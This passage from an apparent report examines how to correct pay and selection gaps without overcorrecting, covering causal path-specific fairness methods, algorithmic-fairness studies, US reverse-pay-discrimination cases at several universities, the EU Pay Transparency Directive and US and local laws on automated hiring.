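| Statistical parity | $5,000 | $23,000 | Overshoots by $2,000 |
| Treat all hours as legitimate | $2,000 | $20,000 | Falls short by $1,000 |
| Remove the men's bonus and the overtime effect | $3,000 | $21,000 | Removes only the unfair part |

The second correction treats hours as a *resolving variable*, Kilbertus and colleagues' term for a factor that sex influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows *unresolved discrimination* if a path of arrows runs from the sensitive attribute to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. *CausalPre* has a similar rule for admissible attributes, and both rules accept or reject a factor as a whole. Adding overtime offers to the diagram does not change the result, because the path from sex to offers to hours to pay still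 passes through hours.

Path-specific fairness judges each path separately. For the overtime path, let O stand for overtime offers, H for hours, Y for pay, m for men, f for women and E for an average among women. Following the general formula that Nabi and Shpitser use, the *path-specific effect* is:

PSE = E[Y(f, H(f, O(m)))] − E[Y(f, H(f, O(f)))]

In the formula, O(m) is the overtime that managers would offer women if they treated them as they treat men. H(f, O(m)) is the hours women would then work, with every other influence on their hours unchanged. Y(f, H(f, O(m))) is what the company would pay for those hours on the women's pay scale. Women would average 38 hours and $19,000 instead of 36 hours and $18,000, so the effect of the change in overtime offers is $1,000. Adding the direct effect, the $2,000 bonus, gives $3,000.

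The order of the steps can matter. If the company paid men $550 an hour instead of giving them a bonus, the two lost hours would be worth $1,000 at the women's rate and $1,100 at the men's. The analyst would again have to choose a reference rate.

*Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) shows how to apply such a correction to individuals. It defines a decision as fair to a person if the decision would have been the same had the sensitive attribute been different along the unfair paths. The method corrects the recorded values that discrimination has changed and keeps the rest. In the pay example, it would credit each woman with two more hours than she worked and add the bonus. A woman who works 36 hours would earn $21,000, and one who works 40 would earn $23,000.

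This correction gives women $1,000 more than men who work the same hours. That would be reverse discrimination under conditional statistical parity, but under the causal model it is pay that women would have earned if managers had shared out the overtime fairly. But like the flat raise considered earlier, the correction also pays women who never wanted overtime.

Zhang and Bareinboim studied deliberate preferences that an organisation adopts after it has blocked the unfair paths. They accept a preference up to the size of the remaining gap, and call it reverse discrimination only beyond that, when the other group is behind in both treatment and outcome. The remaining gap in the example is $2,000, so statistical parity is exactly at their limit. Žliobaitė and colleagues would already call it reverse discrimination, because women would earn more than comparable men. Zhang and Bareinboim's limit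 is a weaker protection because it only prevents a reversal of the totals.

### Induced discrimination

Deleting a sensitive attribute can cause induced discrimination, because other attributes gain influence in its place. In an example by Grabowicz and colleagues, loan clerks set interest rates by salary and race and ignore postcodes. A model trained on these decisions without data on race uses postcodes instead, and gives them more weight the more closely they correlate with race.

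Their remedy is to train the model with race first, so that race and not the postcode accounts for the discrimination. The model then predicts the outcome for each applicant as if they belonged to each racial group in turn, and averages the predictions according to the groups' shares of the population:

ŷ(x) = Σ_z P(z) × ŷ(x, z)

Here x is the applicant's other details, z is a racial group, P(z) is that group's share, and ŷ is a prediction. An applicant's own race no longer affects the result, and postcodes gain no new influence.

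In the earlier simulation, where men had to score above 65 and women above 75, averaging would give every applicant who scored 66 to 75 a 50% chance of admission, whichever programme they applied to. If the university drew lots at those odds, each programme would admit 30% of its male applicants and 30% of its female applicants, the same share that an unbiased committee with a pass mark of 70 would admit.

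Grabowicz and colleagues compared their method with existing ones on artificial data for which they wrote the decision rule. In one scenario, the sensitive attribute directly affected decisions. Deleting that attribute increased the influence of a correlated one, while their method kept the correlated attribute's influence stable and left a smaller gap between groups than deletion did.

The second scenario contained no discrimination. Decisions depended on a single factor that happened to be correlated with the sensitive attribute. Two existing methods nevertheless treated people differently by group to cancel the effect of this correlation, which Grabowicz and colleagues describe as reverse discrimination. One was reweighing, the method by Kamiran and Calders. The other, calibrated equalized odds, adjusts finished predictions to balance the groups' error rates. Both were less accurate than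 the averaging method. (A chart caption omits the zero that takes the sensitive attribute out of the decision rule, but the text says plainly that this scenario has no discrimination.)

A third type of method trains a model under a fairness constraint. The more an irrelevant attribute correlated with the sensitive one, the more these models used it, much like the hiring program that favoured long hair.

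This is stronger evidence of overcorrection than a fall in one group's selection rate, because the researchers knew there was nothing to correct. The main limitation is that they tested only simple models on artificial data.

On three real datasets (criminal defendants, German borrowers and the Adult records), most of the other methods left smaller gaps between groups than averaging did. But they either used the sensitive attribute or changed the influence of attributes correlated with it, and some were much less accurate. In the Adult data, averaging preserved the influence of attributes including "husband", which gives nearly the same information as a person's sex, and preserving that influence is a benefit only if it was fair to begin with.

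Grabowicz and colleagues propose correcting attributes that discrimination has already distorted. If discrimination lowered an applicant's salary, the bank should first estimate what the salary would have been without it, then use that estimate in the lending model. They warn that skipping the first step, deliberately or not, leaves indirect discrimination in place.

They also criticise path-specific methods for correcting everyone to an arbitrary baseline. In the pay example, a company that takes men as the baseline raises women's pay by $3,000, and one that takes women as the baseline cuts men's pay by $3,000. If the company has equal numbers of each, averaging raises women's pay by $1,500 and cuts men's by $1,500. All three leave the fair gap of $2,000, but only averaging keeps the wage bill the same.

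Grabowicz, Perello and Takatsu (2023), in *Learning from Discriminatory Training Data*, add that a path labelled as fair can allow redlining if nothing limits the influence along it. For example, a university that accepts choice of programme as a fair path would allow a classifier that made medicine harder to enter because women apply there. They propose training methods on discriminatory decisions and testing them on fair ones, so that a method does not score well by reproducing old bias.

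### Business necessity and earlier decisions

Recent work borrows the *business necessity* test from US employment law to decide which paths to permit. *Tuning Derivatives for Causal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Edström, Barros and colleagues, 2026) requires a predictor to block influence along forbidden paths and to reproduce the legitimate influence along permitted ones. The second requirement rules out corrections that cancel the effect of a legitimate factor. The method is designed for attributes measured on a continuous scale, such as age.

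In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) applied a similar division to AI systems that score job applicants. They generated 60,884 CVs for five occupations from US population statistics, so that education and experience varied with sex and race roughly as they do among real workers. They treated education and experience as the business-necessity path, and names and home states as the redlining path. They examined 120 combinations of model, occupation, CV format and sensitive attribute.

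In six combinations, the only significant effect ran through education and experience. Forcing the average scores to match there would overcorrect if these qualifications are a fair reason for different scores. In six others, direct and indirect effects cancelled out, leaving a total gap close to zero, so checking only the total would have missed them. Both kinds of indirect path mattered in 53 combinations.

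Yu and colleagues also found a direct effect in 49 of the 80 combinations in which the CV did not state the applicant's sex or race. They concluded that models infer these attributes from details such as names. This is hard to reconcile with their diagram, which gives names a separate path, so the direct effect may include influence that their estimates failed to assign to the right path. They acknowledge that they have not tested the method on models with a known bias. They also acknowledge that which paths count as fair is a normative question. Nabi and Shpitser made this last point using the example of a fitness test, which may be a fair requirement for construction work but not for accounting.

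AI systems can also generate such profiles. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) considers a model that invents an applicant's education, then employment, then salary. Each answer can influence the next, so an unfair effect on education can carry over into salary unless the user blocks it or accepts it as a business necessity.

One lending decision can distort the data used for later ones. Banks set the terms of a loan as well as deciding whether to grant it, and *A Causal Framework to Measure and Mitigate Non-binary Treatment Discrimination* (2025) points out that those terms can affect repayment. If a bank charges women more interest and more of them default as a result, the default records will make women look like riskier borrowers. A later model that treats repayment history as a legitimate factor would pass on the earlier discrimination.

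The right remedy depends on where the discrimination occurred. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) argues that if race affects lending mainly through finances damaged by past housing and lending discrimination, the remedy lies outside the model, for example in investment in the affected communities. *Can LLMs Synthesize Court-Ready Statistical Evidence?* (2026) describes the same difficulty in criminal sentencing, where earlier biased policing can affect a defendant's prior convictions. Sentencing records also leave out people prosecutors never charged, so comparing sentences can miss bias in charging decisions.

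### Disputed diagrams and hidden causes

A causal model cannot settle a dispute if the two sides disagree about the diagram. In the pay example, the two sides could arrive at corrections from $2,000 to $5,000, depending on how many of the six extra hours they blame on managers.

*FairPFN* (2025) describes a method that does not need a diagram from the user. It learns from many artificial datasets how to remove the causal influence of a sensitive attribute. But it is designed to remove all of that influence, which in the pay example means the full $5,000. The paper leaves the removal of separate paths to future work, and someone still has to decide which influences are fair.

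Hidden common causes can make a correction too small or too large. Suppose an analyst estimates from pay records that each weekly hour adds $500 to pay, but the true effect is $400. The estimate is too high because skilled people work longer and would earn more anyway. If men and women are equally skilled, the six-hour difference accounts for only $2,400 of the gap, and the direct effect of sex is $2,600 instead of $2,000. The unfair part is then $3,400 (the direct effect plus two hours at $400 each), so a correction of $3,000 is too small.

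Chiappa and Gillam note that simple methods such as regression cannot recover the effect when the common cause is unobserved. They suggest estimating the hidden factor with a more elaborate model, which requires its own assumptions. Nabi and Shpitser argue that it is better to wait for a sound method than to make an improper correction that preserves discrimination. But the women remain underpaid while the company waits. The company could remove the men's bonus at once, since it appears in the pay rules, and investigate the overtime separately.

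### Whether sex or race is a separable cause

Drawing an arrow from sex to working hours means assuming that the two are separate. The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann and the philosophers Lily Hu and Robin Dembroff reject this kind of assumption for race, sex or both. They argue that social norms and circumstances help make up these categories, so nobody can change a person's race or sex and hold everything else fixed. Kohler-Hausmann concluded that "racial discrimination cannot be defined as the treatment effect of race".

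Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*, illustrate the objection with a job applicant named Jamal who attended Howard University, a historically Black university. If the applicant were white, the same name and degree would mean something different to an employer. They reply that a cause does not have to be separable from the features that make it up. A bird that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a crimson object because it is red, even though nobody can change the object's redness without changing its shade. Race can cause worse treatment in the same way, as a broad category made up of more specific features. The analyst must still say which features belong to the category, and Mossé and colleagues accept that this involves a moral judgement.

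Leavitt (2026), in *Which Effect of Race?*, questions the premise that a causal effect requires everything else to be equal. Researchers can compare a decision-maker's responses to two people who differ only in race, or to two people who also differ in the traits that tend to go with it. Leavitt reanalysed an experiment on how Hispanic voters judge political candidates. The voters showed no preference for Hispanic candidates when other traits were equal, but preferred them when those traits varied with ethnicity.

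The pay example has the same structure. A man and a woman who work equal hours differ in pay by $2,000, while the average man and the average woman differ by $5,000. The $3,000 correction falls between these figures because it allows only some of the reasons for longer hours to vary with sex. The three figures measure different things, and the choice among them depends on what the company should be held responsible for.

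The philosophical objection has limited force against the two unfair paths, a pay rule and a habit of managers, because the company can change both without anyone having to imagine a woman as a man in every other respect. The objection has more force against the four hours that the example treats as fair. If expectations about women's work at home are part of what it means to be a woman in that society, treating the resulting hours as a separate and neutral factor already assumes a disputed view of gender.

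## Pay corrections that men challenged in court, and the law today

Most employers who correct a pay gap run a regression on the factors they have recorded, without drawing a causal diagram, and treat any remaining gap as the effect of sex. Since the 1970s, several US universities have used such estimates to give raises only to women, or only to women and minority men, and other professors have sued. The judges had to decide which factors a university must account for before it corrects a gap, and how to tell whether a raise is too large.

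Two federal laws apply. The Equal Pay Act of 1963 requires equal pay for men and women who do substantially equal work, unless the difference comes from seniority, merit, output or "any other factor other than sex". It also forbids employers to cut anyone's pay to comply. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids pay discrimination by race or sex, so a literal reading would forbid a raise that only women can receive.

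The Supreme Court departed from a literal reading of Title VII in two cases about training and promotion, *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). It let employers favour an under-represented group if there was a "manifest imbalance" to correct, the plan did not "unnecessarily trammel" other workers' interests, and the plan aimed to reach a balance, not to maintain one. When lower courts applied these conditions to pay, they used the first to examine the unexplained part of the pay gap and the last to examine whether the correction went beyond closing it.

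### The raises at Virginia Commonwealth University

Chapman (1996) wrote the lead opinion in *Smith v. Virginia Commonwealth University*, whose outcome depended on the first condition. The dispute began in 1987, when a student newspaper published faculty salaries. The university's 1,034 male professors earned $10,827 a year more on average than its 385 female professors.

A committee of five men and three women then ran a regression with seven factors besides sex: the national average salary for each professor's discipline and rank, a doctorate, tenure, early tenure, years at the university, other academic experience, and time as a department chair. The regression left an unexplained pay gap of $1,354 in 1989, and a repeat in 1991 found a gap of $1,982.

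The raw gap and the regression cover different groups. The regression included only 770 tenured and tenure-track professors, 187 of them women, and left out clinical staff such as the medical faculty, whose pay followed a separate system. Some of the drop from $10,827 may therefore come from the difference in groups. But if the unexplained gap was similar across the whole faculty, raising women's average pay by $10,827 would have exceeded that gap by about $9,500 on the 1989 estimate and $8,800 on the 1991 estimate. It would also have cost about $4.2 million a year for 385 women, before benefits.

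The university's correction was much smaller. According to the trial judge in *Smith v. Virginia Commonwealth University* (Williams, 1994), the university multiplied $1,354 by the 187 women in the study, for a total of about $253,000, and added the cost of benefits to reach a budget of about $335,000. Women could then apply for a raise by submitting a CV. About 200 were eligible, and all 172 who applied received a raise. The raises ranged from 1% to 40%, with a median of $1,414.

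The committee that awarded the raises gave out about $320,000 as salary, which used nearly all the money that was also meant to cover benefits. The university then added about $100,000 for benefits, bringing the total to $441,791. The raises were about $67,000 larger than the gap they were supposed to close according to the 1989 estimate, but about $51,000 too small according to the 1991 estimate, assuming the same number of women.

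### The factors missing from the study

Five male professors argued that the regression had left out the main reasons for differences in pay. Until then, the university had based raises on annual reviews of teaching, publications, research and service, none of which were in the regression. The committee said it could not measure performance consistently across disciplines, and that rank and tenure served as substitutes. Chapman pointed out that professors receive tenure only once but keep earning merit raises for many years afterwards.

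The regression also left out past administrative work. Administrators earned more, and they kept the higher salary when they returned to teaching. Of the 82 former administrators in the study, 71 were men. The regression's designer said he would have included this factor if he had had the information.

The published figures allow a rough estimate of the effect. About 12.2% of the men in the study and 5.9% of the women were former administrators, a difference of 6.3 percentage points. If each former administrator had kept an extra $5,000 a year, this would account for about $315 of the gap between the sexes. Accounting for the full $1,354 would require about $21,500 each. The calculation ignores any overlap with factors already in the regression, such as time as a department chair. It suggests that past administrative work made the estimate too high but was unlikely to explain all of it.

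The effect of performance is harder to assess. The men's expert, the economist Fred McChesney, cited research at other universities in which the pay gap between the sexes disappeared once researchers accounted for publications, but he had not analysed this university's data. The university's expert, Rebecca Klemm, had tried several other models on the data and found gaps of a similar size. If those models did not measure performance, they could not show its effect.

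### What the appeals court decided

Williams ruled for the university without a trial. Williams saw no harm to men because no man's salary had fallen, the money came from outside the normal budget for raises, and men's chances of later raises and promotions had not changed.

In 1996 the appeals court reversed this decision by nine votes to five. Chapman, writing for six of the nine, held that a regression used to justify raises must include the major factors that determine pay. Whether rank and tenure were good enough substitutes for performance was a disputed question of fact, and a judge may decide a case without a trial only when no disputed fact could change the outcome. The court sent the case back to the lower court to weigh the evidence, without finding that the raises were unlawful or that women had been fairly paid.

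Judge Wilkins, who agreed with the result for different reasons, came closest to addressing overcorrection. The university had calculated the fund by multiplying the average pay gap by the number of women, so any error in the gap would carry over into the fund. Even if women were underpaid, the university might have set aside more than it needed to correct this, and men could not compete for the excess.

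The dissenting judges replied that the men had not identified any woman whose raise was too large. Wilkins answered that identifying such a woman was only one way to prove the point, and that showing the fund was too large was another. Wilkins has the better argument when a correction applies to a group, because raises can be too large on average even when the records are too thin to show which individuals received too much.

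Judge Luttig would have ruled for the men outright, because the university had based its raises on a study that omitted what the university admitted were the main determinants of pay. Chief Judge Wilkinson objected that raises based on sex would divide a university into competing groups. That objection applies to any correction restricted to one sex, even an accurate one.

### Whether to assume that men and women perform equally well

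The committee had assumed that the university's men and women were equally productive on average. Judge Michael, writing for the five dissenters, defended this assumption. He argued that performance reviews exist to compare individuals, so they are a poor guide to differences between large groups. If reviews did rate men higher on average, in his view, that would mean the reviews favoured men. If the reviews were accurate, men and women would score the same on average, and including performance in the analysis would change nothing.

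Luttig objected that the regression was supposed to test whether pay differences came from sex or from performance, and it could not do that if its designers had already ruled out performance. He added that the women might have performed better than the men, in which case the study had understated the discrimination against them.

Michael's first step is somewhat persuasive. At this university, the department heads and deans who recommended pay also judged merit, so their ratings could be a tainted variable. An employer who had to accept such ratings before correcting a gap might never correct it. Equal performance is also a reasonable starting assumption when nobody has measured performance.

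The second step goes too far because it would treat any evidence of a difference as evidence of bias. The 583 men and 187 women in the study had different careers, and the two groups' average output could differ for many reasons, including unequal teaching loads or time away from work. Some of those reasons might themselves be unfair, but the way to find out is to examine them. For example, researchers could run the regression with and without publications and teaching hours, which do not depend on a dean's opinion.

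Michael also argued that a missing factor counts as "major" only if someone shows it has a statistically significant effect. This requires people who challenge a study to do a second one. The rule is a sensible way to prevent idle objections, but it is odd to apply it to performance here, since the university itself said performance had determined pay.

### Nebraska and Northern Illinois

Four other appeals raised similar questions:

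| Case | The correction | Result on appeal |
|---|---|---|
| *Dawes* (1975) | Nebraska raised 33 women to a minimum set by a formula | The men won |
| *Ende* (1985) | Northern Illinois gave women $150,000 a year in raises | The university won |
| *Maitland* (1998) | Minnesota gave women $3 million in raises under a settlement | Sent back for trial |
| *Rudebusch* (2002) | Northern Arizona raised women and minority men to a predicted salary | Partly sent back |

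*Board of Regents of the University of Nebraska v. Dawes* (Heaney, 1975) concerned a formula based on men's salaries in two colleges. A bachelor's degree counted for $8,000, a master's for another $2,000 and a doctorate for $3,000 more, with further amounts for specialisation, experience and merit. The university applied the formula to 125 women and raised the 33 who were paid less than the formula salary up to it. It did not do the same for the 92 of the 272 men who were also paid less than the formula salary.

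The court held that this broke the Equal Pay Act. The university had chosen the factors that made two people comparable, so it could not refuse the resulting minimum to men. The figures also gave little sign that women were worse off, since 34% of the men were below the minimum, compared with 26% of the women. The trial court had calculated that men averaged $1,337 above the formula and women $744 above it, which suggested that women were worse off, but Heaney doubted these averages. Witnesses disagreed about whether there had been any discrimination against women.

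The evidence was much stronger in the second case. In *Ende v. Board of Regents of Regency Universities*, Fairchild (1985) noted that nobody disputed that Northern Illinois University had underpaid women because of their sex. A regression put the total shortfall at about $150,000 a year, and the university distributed that amount. Each woman earned points, worth 60 cents a month each, for a salary below the male average for her rank, for more years in that rank than the average man, and for length of service.

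An independent statistician, Donna Brogan, found that sex predicted salaries before the raises but not afterwards. Her analysis directly tested whether the raises had overcorrected, and few of the other universities had comparable evidence. The court concluded that the raises gave women the pay they would have had without discrimination, so the difference in treatment was based on a "factor other than sex". Applying the formula to men as well would have preserved the old gap at a higher level of pay.

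A correction that is right on average can still be wrong for individuals. Russell Ende and Inez Bishop were both full professors of elementary education with similar lengths of service. Before the raises, Ende earned $2,025 a month and Bishop $1,975. Afterwards, Bishop earned $2,240, which was $215 more than Ende. The court accepted that Bishop might have earned this much without discrimination, because women had generally been promoted more slowly and given smaller merit raises. But the record contained nothing about Bishop's own career.

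Academic field is another possible explanation. The formula compared each woman with the average man of her rank across the whole university, although professors in fields such as business earned more than those in elementary education. A woman in a low-paying department could therefore receive points for her field as well as for discrimination, while a woman in a high-paying department received too few. Fairchild acknowledged this weakness, but the men had offered no evidence of how large it was. They had argued that every man should receive the formula raise, instead of trying to show that particular women had received too much.

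### Three estimates at Minnesota

The estimated pay gap at the University of Minnesota depended on which factors the analyst accepted. Bowman (1998), in *Maitland v. University of Minnesota*, described three estimates from the same salary records. The women's statistician left out rank and market salaries, reasoning that discrimination had influenced both, and found gaps of 4.1% to 10.3%. The university's study included both and found a gap of 2%, too small to distinguish from chance. The two sides then agreed on a model that included some of the disputed factors, and they based the raises on its estimate of 6%.

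A 6% raise left women about 4% ahead of comparable men if the true gap was 2%, and about 4% behind if it was 10.3%. The compromise was not evidence about which factors were legitimate, though it may have been a sensible way to end the lawsuit. The judge who approved it said that question remained unsettled.

Ian Maitland, a business professor who represented himself for the first six years of the case, argued that there was no gap to correct. The trial court ruled for the university, relying on the women's study. Bowman reversed the ruling because a judge could not choose between conflicting studies without a trial. The appeals court also refused to shield the university's leaders from personal liability at that stage. When they agreed to the raises, they already had their own study showing no significant gap, which gave them "strong reason to believe" that the plan would favour women.

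In *Maitland v. University of Minnesota*, Bowman (2001) rejected further claims of immunity, but the case was settled before a verdict on whether the raises had been lawful. Maitland's lawyers at the Center for Individual Rights reported in *Prof. Maitland settles his case against U. Minnesota* that the university paid $225,000 and promised not to favour or disfavour any employee in pay because of sex.

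### Northern Arizona, where the court found an overshoot

*Rudebusch v. Hughes* (McKeown, 2002) concerned a plan that covered race as well as sex. In the late 1980s, women at Northern Arizona University earned on average over $8,000 a year less than men, and minority professors earned over $6,700 less than others. In 1993 the university's president, Eugene Hughes, used a regression to predict what a white man with the same rank, experience and discipline would earn. Only women and minority men paid less than predicted received raises, at a total cost of $207,613. White men received no raises, whatever their pay.

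The regression left out merit, and its estimates were weak. The smallest unexplained gap it found between minority and white professors was $87. Of the 493 professors, 85 women and minority men and 192 white men earned less than the regression predicted. Two consultants who preferred a different method later calculated raises totaling $164,410 for 93 people, but concluded that the pay differences were too small to establish that sex or race had caused them.

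McKeown rejected the white men's main argument, that the university should have considered them for raises too. The money was available only because the university had set out to correct a gap, and nothing suggested that white men who earned less than predicted did so because of their race or sex. But the court was concerned that raising every low-paid woman to the predicted salary might pay women more than they would have earned without discrimination, because the prediction was an average and some white men always earn less than their group's average. No jury had considered whether the raises were "more than remedial", so the court sent that question back.

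The men eventually won on that issue. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Rudebusch v. State of Arizona* records that the trial judge found the university liable in June 2004 and entered a judgment for damages in February 2007. It lists the amount paid as $1,601,225, nearly eight times the first-year cost of the original raises. The Chronicle of Higher Education's *White, Male Professors in Arizona Win Judgment* (2006) reports that the judge had ruled that the university overcompensated women and minority professors, and that 40 white men were to share most of the money.

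*Legal Issues and Statistical Approaches to Reverse Pay Discrimination in Higher Education* (Eckes and Toutkoushian, 2006) describes both *Maitland* and *Rudebusch* as victories for the universities, but in each case the appeals court overturned at least part of a judgment in the university's favour.

### Five ways to calculate a raise

Eckes and Toutkoushian also use salary records to explain what went wrong in Arizona. The records come from a lawsuit over women's pay and cover 1,328 professors at a large public university, 889 men and 439 women. Men earned $68,073 on average and women $55,027, a gap of $13,046. Differences in rank, experience, degrees and department explained about 85% of the gap. A single regression for both sexes left $1,854 unexplained, while separate regressions for men and women left $1,711 when the men's was the reference.

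Equalising the raw averages would therefore have overshot by more than $11,000 per woman if all the factors were legitimate. Rank is the most doubtful factor, because promotions may have been biased. About 48% of the men were full professors but only 28% of the women, and full professors earned about $23,000 more than otherwise similar junior colleagues. Based on the published coefficients, differences in rank account for about $4,100 of the gap. If biased promotions caused all of those differences, the unfair part would be close to $6,000 instead of $1,854, still less than half of the raw gap.

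The next step is to turn an average gap into individual raises. Let Y be a professor's actual salary. Let Ŷ_m be the salary that the men's regression predicts for someone with the same record, Ŷ_own the prediction from the regression for the professor's own sex, and Ŷ_other the prediction from the regression for the other sex. A bar marks an average for the professor's sex. The five formulas are:

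1. Average Ŷ_m − average Ŷ_own, the same raise for everyone of that sex
2. Average Ŷ_m − Ȳ, also the same raise for everyone
3. Ŷ_m − Y, the individual's shortfall from the men's prediction
4. Ŷ_m − Ŷ_own, the difference between two predictions for the individual
5. Ŷ_other − Ŷ_own, the gain from being paid like the other sex

Because a university can hardly cut salaries, formulas 3 to 5 apply only when the result is positive. Eckes and Toutkoushian calculated what each would cost for women, and what it would cost if men could claim under the same formula:

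| Formula | Women with a raise | Cost for women | Men with a raise | Cost for men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, single regression | 439 | $813,906 | 0 | $0 |
| 1 or 2, separate regressions | 439 | $751,129 | 0 | $0 |
| 3 | 257 | $1,848,016 | 485 | $2,950,969 |
| 4 | 245 | $1,560,825 | 0 | $0 |
| 5 | 245 | $1,560,825 | 301 | $1,480,795 |

Formula 3 is essentially what Northern Arizona used, and it costs more than twice as much as closing the average gap. For example, suppose five men and five women in the same job earn $46,000, $48,000, $50,000, $52,000 and $54,000. Both groups average $50,000, so there is no gap to close. If the employer raises the two lowest-paid women to $50,000, women's average rises to $51,200, because the women who earn more than $50,000 keep their higher pay.

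In the university data, formula 3 gives women an average raise of about $4,210, including those who receive nothing. The unexplained gap was $1,711, so women would end up about $2,500 ahead of comparable men. Formula 4 would put them about $1,840 ahead. This overshoot comes from correcting only the shortfalls. It differs from the one that Žliobaitė and colleagues described because it occurs even though the regression allows for rank, experience and department.

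### Why half the men fall below their predicted pay

Under formula 3, 485 of the 889 men (55%) could also claim a raise, because they earned less than the regression predicted for men like them. The pattern at Northern Arizona was similar. Regressions normally produce results like this, so this one is not evidence that the university underpaid men.

The men's regression is fitted to men's salaries, so the differences between their actual and predicted salaries average zero, and some men are always paid less than predicted. In this case slightly more than half were, because a smaller number of very well-paid men pulled the average up. The typical man was paid $811 less than predicted.

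A man below the line may have published less, negotiated badly or worked in a specialty with low demand. He may also have been treated unfairly for a reason other than his sex, such as a department head's grudge. But he is being compared with other men, so the comparison cannot show that he earns less because he is a man. An individual woman's shortfall could have any of these causes too. The evidence of sex discrimination comes from women's average shortfall, which should be zero if sex makes no difference and the regression includes the right factors.

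The figures also support the court's reasoning in *Ende*. If the university applied formula 3 to both sexes, it would spend $4.8 million. Women's average pay would rise by about $4,210 and men's by about $3,320, so the $1,711 gap would shrink only to about $820. A new regression line would then be higher, and about half of the men would fall below it.

Formula 5 compares the men's regression with the women's, which predicted a higher salary for 301 men. Some differences between the two regressions are based on very few people. For example, a professional degree adds about $7,200 to a salary in the women's regression and subtracts about $4,600 in the men's, but only 3% of the women, about 13 people, had one.

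Eckes and Toutkoushian favour equal raises for all women because they cost less and give men no claim under the same formula. Men have no claim partly because their average pay always equals the average the formula predicts for them. But equal raises also go to women who were never underpaid, and courts have tended to prefer individual review. McKeown wrote that raises should be related in some way to individual merit. A university could satisfy both concerns by basing the total on the average gap, as Northern Illinois did, then dividing it according to individual records and checking afterwards whether sex still predicts pay.

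### The European Union's pay transparency rules

The EU's Pay Transparency Directive, adopted in 2023, now requires employers to look for unexplained pay gaps themselves. Member states had until 7 June 2026 to write it into national law. Employers with at least 150 workers must first report their pay gaps by June 2027, and those with 100 to 149 workers by June 2031.

Employers must report the overall gap between men's and women's average pay, but their duty to act depends on the gap among workers who do the same work or work of equal value. They must group these workers using objective, gender-neutral criteria such as skills, effort, responsibility and working conditions. If men's and women's average pay in any group differs by at least 5%, the employer must justify the difference by such criteria or remedy it within six months. If it does neither, it must examine its pay system jointly with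 workers' representatives.

This is close to conditional statistical parity. Suppose a company pays all managers €60,000 and all clerks €30,000, and 60% of its men but only 30% of its women are managers. Men average €48,000 and women €39,000, an overall gap of almost 19%. The company must report this gap, but it pays men and women in the same job equally and does not have to equalise the overall averages. Raising women's pay to equalise them would create the kind of pay gap within jobs that the directive is meant to remove.

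The comparison is limited because the 5% threshold decides only when the joint examination begins, so a woman whose employer underpays her by 4% can still bring a claim. Comparing managers with managers also does not reveal whether the company promoted men unfairly. The directive addresses working hours more directly, because it counts both annual and hourly pay. A difference in hours affects annual pay but not hourly pay, unless part-time staff also earn less per hour.

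### US law after *Ricci* and *Ames*

US law has become less favorable to group-based corrections since the university cases. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the city of New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of promotion exams for firefighters because no Black candidate had scored high enough to fill the vacancies. The city said it feared a lawsuit over *disparate impact*, the legal term for a practice that unintentionally harms one group more than another. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

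The Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4, holding that an employer may not take a race-based step to avoid disparate impact unless it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable. A large difference in pass rates was not enough, because the city would be liable only if the exams were unrelated to the job or if it had refused an equally good alternative with less disparate impact. In this report's terms, the city had acted on the total gap without asking whether job-related knowledge explained it.

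*Ricci* concerned exams and race. The Court did not say whether its standard replaces the looser "manifest imbalance" test for voluntary plans like those at the universities. If it does, an employer would need stronger evidence than Virginia Commonwealth had. An employer that equalised average pay would have trouble defending the change under either test, because a raw gap does not show whether anyone was underpaid.

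*Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025) made it easier for members of majority groups to sue. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, claimed that her employer had passed her over for one job and removed her from another in favour of gay colleagues. Because she belonged to a majority group, the lower court had required additional evidence that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against majorities. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement because Title VII protects every individual on the same terms.

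The ruling matters most when an employer's motive is uncertain. The male professors in the cases above did not need it to show that sex played a part, because the universities had openly restricted the raises. It would help a man who suspected a hidden adjustment, such as one built into a pay formula or a hiring program. He would still have to prove discrimination, and for claims of unequal treatment Title VII generally requires that it be intentional. A designer who accidentally makes too large a correction may still have used sex deliberately to set it, and that could be enough to prove intent even if the designer did not mean to leave men worse off.

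In January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246, which had required federal contractors to take affirmative action and led to the government's review of pay at Northern Illinois. In April, he ordered federal agencies to give enforcement of disparate-impact rules the lowest priority and to begin repealing some of them. In September, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, told its staff to close its remaining disparate-impact cases. In December, the Justice Department removed its disparate-impact rules for organisations it funds.

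These steps do not repeal Title VII, which Congress amended in 1991 to include disparate impact explicitly. Workers can still sue over disparate impact, and employers must still give men and women equal pay for equal work. The steps reduce federal pressure on employers to watch their group totals, which may lead to fewer excessive corrections. They may also leave more real discrimination undiscovered, because a difference in totals is often the first sign of it, as it was at Virginia Commonwealth.

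### Laws on automated decisions

The same 1991 amendments to Title VII bar employers from adjusting scores, using different pass marks or otherwise altering the results of employment tests on the basis of race or sex. A program that accepts women at a lower score than men would seem to break this rule if its score counts as a test result, which is unsettled for many screening programs. The reject-option method of Kamiran and colleagues, which changes uncertain decisions according to each person's sex, is therefore legally riskier for a US employer than a method that alters only the training data. The legally safer method is not always fairer to individuals, because a program that cannot use sex openly may favour people with long hair instead.

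Some laws require employers to measure differences between groups but not to account for what explains them. Since July 2023, New York City has enforced a law that requires employers using automated hiring tools to commission a yearly bias audit. The auditor divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. If a tool accepted 24% of women and 36% of men, as the fair university did in the earlier example, the published ratio for women would be 0.67, even if the tool treated men and women alike within every type of job. The law does not require employers to equalise the rates, but an employer that wanted a better-looking ratio would have a reason to do so.

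Illinois, by contrast, has barred employers since January 2026 from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for such a group. The postcode rule covers one form of redlining, but employers still have to work out which other attributes act as substitutes and which are legitimate.

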